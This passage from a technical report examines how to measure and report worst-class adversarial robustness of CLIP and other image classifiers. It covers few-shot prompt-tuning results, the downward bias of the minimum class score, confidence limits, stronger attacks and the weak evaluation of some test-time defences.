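Even when a model can recognise every class in clean images, its average accuracy under attack may be so low that some class must be near zero. Undefended CLIP is the extreme case. In Jiang and colleagues' tests at 1/255, it averaged 61.5% on clean images and 2.7% under PGD-10, while adversarially fine-tuned models averaged between 20% and 29% under the same attack. Accuracy on individual datasets can be even lower than the average across them. Under PGD-100, Naghavian and Tavassolipour measured 14.3% for undefended CLIP on Caltech101, but 0.11% on StanfordCars, 0.03% on EuroSAT and 0.00% on FGVC-Aircraft.

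Very low averages also give a minimum for the number of failed classes. Each class above zero needs at least one correctly classified image. With N test images, K classes and an average robust accuracy a, the number Z of classes at zero therefore satisfies

$$Z \ge K - aN$$

FGVC-Aircraft has 100 classes and 3,333 test images. Zhou and colleagues tuned AdvVP on ImageNet only, then tested it on FGVC-Aircraft at 4/255 with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its average robust accuracy was 0.12%, or about four correct images, so at least about 96 classes had none. AdvVP averaged below 1% on eight of the 11 datasets in this test. The other methods averaged between 1.0% and 1.3% on FGVC-Aircraft. Even the best of these classified only about 44 images correctly, which would leave at least 56 classes at zero.

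Low averages also occur when the model trains on the dataset itself. With one shot per class on EuroSAT, FAP classified 31.4% of the clean images correctly but scored 0.00% under PGD-100 in all three runs, so all ten classes were at zero.

At higher averages, it is possible for no class to be at zero. FAP's 8.0% on FGVC-Aircraft with 16 shots corresponds to about 266 correct images, enough for every class to have two or three. The average shows only that the weakest class is at 8.0% or below. Whether that class is at zero depends on how unevenly the correct images are spread across the classes.

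### Similar classes and small margins

Fine-grained datasets pose a further problem because their classes resemble one another in both text and images. FGVC-Aircraft, for example, has separate classes for the Boeing 737-300 and 737-400. Similarity between classes also lowers robust accuracy in ordinary classifiers, but CLIP's decision rule makes the mechanism visible.

Let z be an image embedding and t_i and t_j the text embeddings of two classes, all scaled to length 1. The model prefers class i to class j when the difference between the two cosine similarities is positive:

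$$\cos(z,t_i)-\cos(z,t_j) = z\cdot(t_i-t_j) \le \|t_i-t_j\|$$

The margin between two classes can't exceed the distance between their text embeddings. If the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is 0.98, that distance is 0.2, so the margin is at most 0.2 however clear the image is.

Close text embeddings alone don't make a class easy to attack, however, because they also reduce the effect of the attack on the margin. The shift in the image embedding that an attacker needs to reach the boundary is at least

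$$d_{ij}(z) = \frac{z\cdot(t_i-t_j)}{\|t_i-t_j\|}$$

Suppose an aircraft image has a margin of 0.01 between two classes whose text embeddings are 0.2 apart, and an animal image has a margin of 0.1 between two classes whose text embeddings are 1.0 apart. The attacker has to move the aircraft image's embedding by 0.05 and the animal image's embedding by 0.1. A tenfold difference in margin therefore becomes only a twofold difference in the necessary shift.

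The images matter as much as the names. If μ_i and μ_j are the mean image embeddings of the two classes, the classes' mean signed distances from the boundary, positive on each class's own side, sum to at most ‖μ_i − μ_j‖. When photographs of two aircraft types have nearly the same embeddings, at least one type must be close to the boundary on average. Close text embeddings add a separate risk, because the small difference between them may point in a direction that has little to do with how the aircraft differ in appearance, and one class can then lie mostly on the wrong side of the boundary.

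Shao and colleagues measure this confusion with the class-wise matching margin (CMM). H_ij is the mean similarity between images of class i and the text for class j, and

$$\mathrm{CMM}_i = H_{ii} - \max_{j\ne i} H_{ij}$$

A negative CMM means that a class's images are, on average, closer to another class's text than to their own. Shao and colleagues compared more than 200 templates on eight datasets and found that the mean CMM of the weakest tenth of classes was roughly proportional to the accuracy of the weakest classes. They used only clean images, so the idea that a low CMM also predicts failure under attack is plausible but remains an inference.

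How far an attacker can shift an image's embedding depends on the image encoder. *Robust CLIP* (2024), the paper behind FARE, measures how far an attack at 4/255 moves ImageNet embeddings. The average loss, which grows with that distance, was 904 for undefended CLIP and 82 for a FARE model trained at the same budget. Text prompt tuning can't reduce this shift because it doesn't change the image encoder. This probably explains much of why AdvTP, with 16 shots, averaged 60.7% on clean images but only 6.4% under PGD-100.

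The results in the table only partly fit the explanation. Under attack, FAP kept about a third of its clean accuracy on FGVC-Aircraft and StanfordCars, compared with about three quarters on Caltech101, whose classes are much more varied. But it kept 71% on Flowers102, which is also fine-grained, so similar classes are not always fragile. The differences in colour and shape between flowers may survive a small perturbation better than the details that separate two aircraft, though no one has tested this on individual classes.

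### Training images that represent a class badly

With so few training images, some classes may get ones that represent them poorly. Suppose that a fifth of the photographs in every class show the aircraft from the front. The chance that a class's training images include no front view is 80% with one shot, 41% with four and 3% with 16. In a dataset of 100 classes, we would expect about 80, 41 and 3 classes, respectively, to have no front view in training. This need not reduce a class's accuracy to zero, but the model gets no direct help with front-view photographs of that class.

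Zhou and colleagues conclude from the variation between their runs that few-shot results depend on the quality of the examples. On Flowers102, FAP's accuracy under PGD-100 had a standard deviation of 12.7 points with two shots and 0.7 with 16. But the runs may differ in more than their training images, and some appear to have failed on a whole dataset. FAP's clean accuracy on OxfordPets was 64.2% with two shots, 42.1% with four (with a standard deviation of 29.5 points) and 79.5% with eight. A drop that large suggests unstable training more than a few unrepresentative images. The variation is therefore good evidence that few-shot results are fragile, but only weak evidence about individual classes.

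Classes without training images do worse still. When Zhou and colleagues trained FAP with 16 shots on half of the classes, its accuracy under attack averaged 38.1% on those classes and 21.9% on the rest. Chen and colleagues tracked the loss during training on Caltech101 at 4/255. The loss on attacked test images stayed stable for classes in the training set but rose for unseen classes, where the gap between the losses on attacked and clean images kept widening.

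Chen and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, features that help against the attack on the training classes but don't carry over to others. They illustrate this with images that have only two features. The first keeps its meaning in the new classes, while the second separates the training classes twice as widely but has the opposite meaning in the new ones. Ordinary adversarial prompt tuning relied on the second feature and had zero robust accuracy on the new classes. Their method, ADAPT, trains decoy prompts to pick up such shortcuts and keeps the main prompt at right angles to them. The toy example shows that a class can fail because of what the model learned from other classes, even when the failed class has a usable feature of its own. It doesn't establish how often this happens with photographs, which are more complicated.

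### Why a rising average need not lift the weakest class

More training images raise the average considerably. The table gives Zhou and colleagues' averages over the 11 datasets under PGD-100.

| Method | 1 shot (%) | 2 shots (%) | 4 shots (%) | 8 shots (%) | 16 shots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTP | 3.75 | 4.33 | 4.55 | 5.71 | 6.42 |
| AdvVP | 14.04 | 13.20 | 13.08 | 13.77 | 14.28 |
| AdvVLP | 9.01 | 14.18 | 18.80 | 26.62 | 30.84 |
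| AdvMaPLe | 8.58 | 12.36 | 18.07 | 25.78 | 32.98 |
| FAP | 7.88 | 14.05 | 19.59 | 29.51 | 34.61 |

FAP gains 26.7 points from one shot to 16. Nearly half of that gain comes from Flowers102, EuroSAT and OxfordPets, while ImageNet and FGVC-Aircraft gain less than 8 points each. Gains can be just as uneven between the classes of one dataset. On FGVC-Aircraft, FAP rose from 0.07% to 7.97%. If 20 classes had reached 40% and the other 80 had stayed at zero, the average would be 8%. The training objective allows this because it minimises the mean loss. The classes also share a prompt, which makes the problem worse for a class when changes to the prompt that would help it hurt most of the others.

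On clean images, average accuracy can rise while accuracy on the weakest classes falls. When Shao and colleagues replaced the single template with an ensemble on ImageNet, overall accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.2%, but accuracy on the ten weakest classes fell from 3.2% to 1.2%. On Food101, the average rose from 88.4% to 89.0% while the worst class fell from 51.2% to 37.6%. A larger model doesn't always help the worst class either. With template ensembles on Caltech101, moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 raised the average from 87.7% to 90.6% but lowered the worst class from 17.2% to 10.3%.

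Results from 2025 and 2026 are much higher than FAP's, but they are averages too. Ghiasvand and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA tuning with AdvCLIP-LoRA under PGD-20 with a perturbation budget of 2, presumably 2/255. The table shows results for four of their eight datasets, with ten perturbation updates per training step.

| Dataset | LoRA, 16 shots (%) | AdvCLIP-LoRA, 1 shot (%) | AdvCLIP-LoRA, 4 shots (%) | AdvCLIP-LoRA, 16 shots (%) |
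|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5.51 | 22.38 | 45.07 | 57.56 |
| Caltech101 | 31.05 | 40.76 | 89.36 | 91.98 |
| DTD | 9.30 | 6.14 | 44.48 | 58.69 |
| Food101 | 2.45 | 34.47 | 65.41 | 62.17 |

With 16 shots, AdvCLIP-LoRA's clean accuracy on ImageNet was 67.0%, compared with 73.4% for ordinary LoRA. These figures aren't directly comparable with FAP's because the attack, the budget and the image encoder all differ. Ghiasvand and colleagues also left out FGVC-Aircraft, StanfordCars and EuroSAT, which are some of the datasets where a class near zero is most likely. Aircraft and cars are FAP's two weakest datasets at 16 shots, and all ten EuroSAT classes were at zero with one shot.

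*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* reports a 16-shot average robust accuracy of 65.08% across all 11 datasets under PGD-100 at 1/255, almost double FAP's 34.61%. Its method, CLBP, uses the class texts to adjust how the model processes each image, then uses the image to adjust the texts. Part of the defence runs at test time, which makes the attack harder to evaluate. After training on ImageNet alone, CLBP averaged 15.2% on FGVC-Aircraft under PGD-10, against 1.9% for FAP. This is a large improvement on a difficult dataset, but we can't tell from the average whether accuracy improved on the weakest aircraft classes.

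### Three situations behind the same zero

A worst-class accuracy of zero can occur in three different kinds of model. One is an undefended model, which may recognise a class well in clean images but fail on all classes under attack. In the CLBP paper's tests on StanfordCars, undefended CLIP classified 52.0% of clean images correctly and 0.02% under PGD-10 at 1/255. That 0.02% is about two of the dataset's 8,041 test images, so nearly all of its 196 classes were at zero. The worst-class figure adds little in this case, because the average already shows that the model has no useful defence.

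A defended model may instead protect most classes and fail on one, in which case the worst-class accuracy exposes a failure that the average hides. The nearest published example is an ordinary classifier, the CIFAR-100 model of Pethick and colleagues mentioned earlier, which averaged 28% with its worst class at zero.

Finally, the model may never recognise the class, as with CLIP's ten failed ImageNet classes. Its robust accuracy on the class is then zero at every perturbation budget, and a stronger defence can't help unless it also improves clean accuracy.

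The average robust accuracy and the clean accuracy of the failed class are enough to separate the clear cases:

| Situation | Average robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the failed class |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, weak everywhere | Near zero | Above zero, possibly high |
| Defended model with one failed class | Well above zero | Above zero |
| Class never recognised | Any value | Zero |

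Evaluators should check clean accuracy first, because a class with zero clean accuracy fails even without an attack. The number of classes at zero is also useful because a defended model can have a respectable average and still fail on many classes. On a dataset like FGVC-Aircraft, a model may never recognise some classes and fail on others only under attack, so evaluators have to check each failed class separately.

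The remedy depends on the cause. An undefended model needs adversarial training or another defence. For a defended model with one failed class, the class weights and penalties of the previous section are a natural starting point, although their effect on few-shot CLIP is unknown. A class that CLIP never recognises may need a better name or description. Shao and colleagues used a language model to write descriptions for the classes with the lowest estimated CMM and gave better templates more weight. Clean accuracy on the ten weakest ImageNet classes reached 5.2%, or 26 of 500 images, with an overall accuracy of 67.7%. Better wording helped these classes but did not make them reliable.

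### Larger generative models

Generative vision-language models such as LLaVA answer questions about an image in free text. Class-wise accuracy is harder to define for them because an answer may name a class in many ways or name no class at all. An evaluator could give the model a fixed list of labels, but would still have to attack enough images of every class to measure class-wise accuracy.

The computing needed to measure robustness is a serious obstacle. *Robust CLIP* uses the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 for its main evaluations. It tests the 13-billion-parameter version only on clean images because measuring that version's robustness would have taken too much computing, so it reports neither average nor class-wise robust accuracy for it. LLaVA processes images through a CLIP encoder, so it may also have difficulty with classes that the encoder confuses. But the language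 model changes how the system uses the embeddings, so we can't assume that CLIP's class-wise results apply to LLaVA.

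## Whether a measured zero reflects the model or the test

The three situations in the previous section apply when the measured zero is accurate. A class can also score zero because the test includes few of its images and the model happens to fail on every one. Conversely, a class with little real robustness can score well above zero if the test uses a weak attack, which fails on images where a stronger one would succeed.

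### Why the lowest score tends to be too low

Let A_k now be the accuracy that a model would reach on an unlimited supply of attacked images from class k, with the attack held fixed. Let Â_k be its accuracy on the n_k test images. Each Â_k equals A_k on average, but the minimum is biased downward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_k \hat A_k\right] \;\le\; \min_k \mathbb{E}\left[\hat A_k\right] = \min_k A_k$$

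The inequality holds because the lowest measured score can't be higher than the measured score of the truly weakest class. In the earlier examples, the lowest measured score was below the true worst-class accuracy by an average of 2.4 points for ten equally robust classes with 1,000 images each, and 12.5 points for a hundred classes with 100 images each.

The bias nearly disappears when one class is far weaker than the rest. Tian and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 25.3% on cats and 36.7% on deer, the next weakest class. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so deer would almost never score below cats by chance.

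Noise also makes classes look more unequal than they are. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the variance, come out too high on average. Developers who trust the inflated figure may give up more accuracy than necessary to reduce it. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a correction that subtracts the mean squared standard error σ̂² from the measured variance V:

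$$\hat V = \max\left(0,\; V - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\sigma_k^2\right)$$

With 1,000 test images per class, the correction removes all the variance in the class-wise accuracies of the invented model B, which run from 44% to 48%. It removes only about 2 of the 224 squared points of variance for the PGD-trained model of Tian and colleagues. A TRADES model in the CIFAR-100 results of Zhao and colleagues has a variance of about 317 squared points under AutoAttack, and noise accounts for about 15 of those. The CIFAR-100 classes therefore do differ in robustness, even though 100 images per class are too few to measure the weakest one precisely.

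The workshop report also warns against comparing uncorrected figures across different groupings, because the bias may vary, for example with the number of test images per class.

### How often a zero appears by chance

A class scores zero when the model fails on all n_k of its test images. If the images are independent, this has probability (1 − A_k)^(n_k), and the chance that at least one class scores zero is

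$$P(\text{at least one zero}) = 1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-(1-A_k)^{n_k}\right)$$

Suppose a model's true robust accuracy is 20% on each of 100 classes, and the test set has 20 images per class. Each class has a 0.8²⁰ chance of scoring zero, or about 1.15%. The chance that at least one of the 100 classes scores zero is 1 − (1 − 0.0115)¹⁰⁰, or about 69%. Worst-class accuracy would therefore be 0% on most test sets, even though the model is equally robust on every class. Averaged over many test sets, it would be 1.6%. With 100 images per class, the chance that at least one class scores zero would fall to about two in a hundred million.

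Chance zeros are likely in real few-shot results too. FAP, the prompt tuning method from the previous section, averaged 8.0% accuracy under attack on FGVC-Aircraft, which has about 33 test images in each of its 100 classes. If the true accuracy were 8% in every class, about six classes would still score zero on average. If accuracy varied between classes but had the same overall average, the expected number would be higher. A worst-class accuracy of 0% on this dataset would therefore be no evidence that some aircraft are harder to classify than others, although 30 classes at zero would be.

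The CIFAR-100 model of Pethick and colleagues has an average robust accuracy of 28%, and its worst class scores zero. If every class had a true accuracy of 28%, the chance that any class would score zero on its 100 test images would be less than one in a trillion. At least one class must therefore be much weaker than the average, although its true accuracy may be a few percent rather than zero.

### What a zero rules out

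When a model gets none of a class's n images right, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true accuracy is the value p that would produce this result 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is about 14% for 20 images, 3% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. The Clopper–Pearson limit generalizes this to any number of correct answers.

This limit is valid for a class that the evaluator chose before seeing the results, but it is too low for one picked because it scored zero. In the example above, every class has a true accuracy of 20%, but the 14% limit would exclude that value in every test set where a class scores zero.

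The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the K classes, so 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.05/K. With 100 classes of 20 images each, the limit rises to 32%. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) uses the same correction in another setting, dividing the error among all classes and test images.

The next table applies both limits to the 11 usual few-shot datasets. The numbers of classes and test images come from *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The limits are for a class of average size, and a smaller class would have higher limits.

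| Dataset | Classes | Test images | Images per class | Upper limit, class chosen in advance (%) | Upper limit, corrected for all classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 102 | 2,463 | 24 | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| Caltech101 | 100 | 2,465 | 25 | 11.4 | 26.5 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 3,333 | 33 | 8.6 | 20.4 |
| DTD | 47 | 1,692 | 36 | 8.0 | 17.3 |
| UCF101 | 101 | 3,783 | 37 | 7.7 | 18.4 |
| StanfordCars | 196 | 8,041 | 41 | 7.0 | 18.3 |
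| SUN397 | 397 | 19,850 | 50 | 5.8 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 5.8 | 18.0 |
| OxfordPets | 37 | 3,669 | 99 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| Food101 | 101 | 30,300 | 300 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 8,100 | 810 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

On eight of the 11 datasets, the average class has 50 or fewer test images, and a measured zero is compatible with a true accuracy of 16% or more. A zero is much stronger evidence on OxfordPets, Food101 and EuroSAT.

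For scores above zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin that covers all the classes at once. With n images per class and probability at least 1 − δ, every class satisfies

$$|\hat A_k - A_k| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 points on CIFAR-100. If no class's measured accuracy is off by more than this margin, the measured minimum is also within the margin of the true minimum. Shah and colleagues apply the same inequality to their certified class scores.

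Hoeffding's margin is wider than necessary near 0% and 100%, where measured accuracy varies less. For a CIFAR-100 class with no correct answers, it allows a true accuracy of up to 20%, while the corrected exact limit is 7.3%. Some training methods raise worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 by one or two points, and these gains are therefore hard to distinguish from noise, even when the methods are compared on the same images.

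### Epochs, checkpoints and training images

More test images can't remove the variation that comes from training. Wei and colleagues saw worst-class accuracy change by nearly 10 points between neighbouring epochs. For two independent measurements near 25%, each on 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is only about 2 points, so most of a 10-point change is a real change in the model. A narrow confidence interval for one checkpoint therefore does not show how well the training method protects the weakest class.

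The choice of epochs can reverse a conclusion. Wei and colleagues trained models at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and tested them all at 8/255, averaging each class's accuracy over 20 epochs. In epochs 101 to 120, where average robust accuracy was highest, raising the training budget above 8/255 made the models less robust on birds, cats and deer, but in epochs 181 to 200, class-wise accuracy rose consistently with the budget. Wei and colleagues attribute the later gains to a reduction in robust overfitting.

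Choosing the checkpoint by its test score inflates that score, because the highest score tends to be one that chance has raised. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 25% on the weakest class, and the test uses 1,000 images of it. If the chance errors in their scores were independent, the highest score would average about 27.6%. The real bias is probably smaller because all the checkpoints are tested on the same images. Using the same selection rule for every method, as Zhao and colleagues do, makes comparisons fairer, but it avoids the bias only if the evaluator applies the rule to separate validation images.

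In few-shot tasks, results also depend on which training images are drawn. Three random draws, as in the protocol of Zhou and colleagues, give only a rough idea of this variation. If accuracies from different draws are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the mean of three extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side, so a standard deviation of 5 points would give a margin of about 12 points. Repeating the training doesn't make up for a small test set, because every run uses the same test images, so five runs on 20 images of a class are not equivalent to one run on 100.

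Worst-class accuracy also depends on whether the worst class is picked before or after averaging over training runs. Suppose a task has three classes, and each of three runs leaves a different class at 0% and the other two at 30%. Worst-class accuracy is 0% in every run, but each class averages 20% across runs. Someone who trains the model once should expect one class to fail, although no class is consistently weak. Reporting only one of these figures would hide either the failures or the fact that they move from class to class.

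### How stronger attacks change class-wise results

Temperature-PGD, the attack that Tian and colleagues designed, shows how a weak attack can flatter the weak classes. It is ordinary PGD except that it divides the model's scores f by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

$$S_k = \frac{e^{f_k/T}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{f_c/T}}$$

With this change, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is

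$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{c\ne y} S_c\left(\nabla_x f_c-\nabla_x f_y\right)$$

The gradient is a sum of directions, one towards each wrong class, weighted by the probabilities S_c. If the wrong classes have nearly equal probabilities, these directions can partly cancel, and PGD may make little progress towards any of them. A temperature below 1 puts more weight on the most probable wrong class. The factor 1/T in front of the sum doesn't affect PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient.

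Suppose a cat image has scores of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The direction towards dog gets 1.35 times the weight of the direction towards truck at T = 1, and 20 times at T = 0.1.

Tian and colleagues tried values of 1/T from 2 to 50 and reported the best result for each defence. The table compares these results with PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, where probabilities were flattest for cats and deer.

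| Defence | Average, PGD (%) | Average, Temperature-PGD (%) | Cat, PGD (%) | Cat, Temperature-PGD (%) | Deer, PGD (%) | Deer, Temperature-PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.1 | 51.8 | 25.3 | 25.2 | 36.7 | 33.9 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 54.6 | 29.4 | 26.2 | 40.6 | 35.6 |
| MART | 58.2 | 54.3 | 35.4 | 26.3 | 37.7 | 27.5 |
| HE | 60.7 | 50.4 | 34.5 | 17.6 | 47.9 | 23.0 |

HE ranks second on worst-class accuracy under PGD but last under Temperature-PGD, the stronger attack. It is 9 points above PGD training under the first attack and nearly 8 points below it under the second. MART has the highest worst-class accuracy under both attacks, but its lead over TRADES shrinks from 6 points to 0.1. Under Temperature-PGD, MART's accuracies on cats and deer are so close that chance could decide which class is weakest.

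Zhao and colleagues report a similar effect with AutoAttack. For their CIFAR-100 TRADES model, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered average accuracy by 15% and accuracy on the worst 10% of classes by 43%, both in relative terms. On CIFAR-10, the same change reduced CFA's lead over TRADES in worst-class accuracy from 2.9 points to 0.8.

If PGD breaks every test image in a class, the class's accuracy on those images stays at zero whatever other attacks the evaluator adds. The evaluator can therefore save compute by running a stronger attack only on the images that survived the weaker one.

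### Defences applied at test time

Some defences for CLIP leave its weights unchanged and process each image as it arrives. Researchers often test these defences with attacks designed against the undefended model, which overstates their robustness to an attacker who knows about the defence.

Liu and colleagues' defence DBD is an extreme example. It makes 31 altered copies of an image by cropping, compressing, blurring and similar operations, and measures how their embeddings differ from the original's. If the differences are mostly in the same direction, DBD treats the image as attacked and moves its embedding further in that direction. Liu and colleagues ran PGD-100 at 4/255 on undefended CLIP and tested the defended model on the resulting images. Over ten datasets, it averaged 67.8% accuracy on clean images and 93.8% on attacked ones.

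Liu and colleagues scored only the attacked images, so robust accuracy could exceed clean accuracy, which the usual definition rules out. This happens because the attack uses the true label to push the embedding away from the correct class. DBD reverses the push, so the attack ends up revealing the correct class. Even on images that CLIP had misclassified before the attack, the defended model's accuracy was between 85% and 96% on five datasets. When Liu and colleagues based the attack on CLIP's own predictions instead, accuracy over six datasets was 66.8%, just below the clean accuracy of 67.5%.

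Accuracy fell sharply when the attack took the defence into account, from 99.4% to 1.3% on Caltech101 at a budget of 4/255. Liu and colleagues assume in their main tests that the attacker doesn't know about the defence, which is realistic only while it stays secret. They point out that about 81% of the images from the stronger attack still exceeded DBD's detection threshold. An operator might use the threshold to reject suspicious images, but an attacker could try to stay below it.

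Such results are especially misleading for the weakest class. On FGVC-Aircraft, DBD averaged 29.7% accuracy on clean images and 71.9% on attacked ones. The model could therefore score well under attack on an aircraft type it almost never recognises in clean images, which would hide a true robust accuracy of zero. Counting an image as robust only if the defended model also classifies the clean version correctly prevents this. DBD's average robust accuracy could then be no higher than 29.7%.

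*Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes RITA, a defence that compares many cropped and flipped versions of an image with several text prompts per class. Averaged over eight datasets, RITA's accuracy was 50.5% under a single-step gradient attack, 52.7% under PGD-7 and 55.4% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is normally the strongest of the three but did the least damage here, which is a subtler warning sign that the test may be weak. Zhu and colleagues generated their attacks on the original CLIP, and changes tuned closely to that model may stop working when the image is cropped and flipped.

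They also tried an attack that accounted for the cropping and flipping, which left 53.4% of images correctly classified. An attack with more information should do at least as well as ordinary PGD, so this one probably missed many changes that would have fooled the model. RITA may still offer real protection, but these tests don't show how much.

### A procedure for reporting the weakest class

An evaluator can avoid the downward bias of the minimum by using half of the test images to choose the weakest class and the other half to measure its accuracy. The second half played no part in the choice, so it gives an unbiased estimate of that class's accuracy. In the example with 100 equally robust classes and 20 images each, about 11 classes would score zero on the ten images in the first half. On the second half, those classes would average 20%, their true accuracy.

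The split score is, on average, at or above the true worst-class accuracy, because the evaluator may choose a class that isn't the weakest. The ordinary minimum is at or below it on average, so it is useful to report both.

Splitting also can't make up for a lack of images. If one of the 100 classes really had zero accuracy and the others had 20%, the failed class would tie at zero with about 11 others on the first half. The tied classes would average about 18% on the second half, hiding the failure. With 50 images per class in each half, the failed class would almost always be the only one at zero.

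The full procedure adds little computing to an ordinary robustness test, apart from the repeated training runs:

1. Fix the attack, its settings and the budget in advance. If there is a test-time defence, attack the whole defended system.
2. Choose the checkpoint on validation images, with the same rule for every method.
3. Split each class's test images at random into two halves. Choose the weakest class on one half and score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. If several classes tie, average over them.
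4. Give a confidence interval for every score, with a correction for the number of classes if the same images served to choose the class.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, drawing new training images each time in few-shot tasks. List the worst-class accuracy of each run and the class responsible.
6. Report accuracy on the worst 10% of classes beside the minimum, together with the number of classes at zero and the number of test images per class.

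Splitting the data doesn't necessarily weaken the conclusion. Suppose a CIFAR-100 class is chosen using the first half of the data, and the model gets none of that class's 50 images in the second half right. The 95% upper limit on its accuracy is then 5.8%, with no need to correct for the number of classes. That is slightly lower than the 7.3% limit, which includes the correction, for a class with no correct answers among all 100 images. The 5.8% limit also applies to worst-class accuracy, since the weakest class can't be more accurate than the chosen one.

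Worst-10% accuracy is also biased downward. In the example with 20 images per class, it would average about 6%, although every class has a true accuracy of 20%. Choosing the weakest ten classes on half of each class's images and scoring them on the other half removes this bias. The score then uses 100 images, instead of the ten available for a single worst class.
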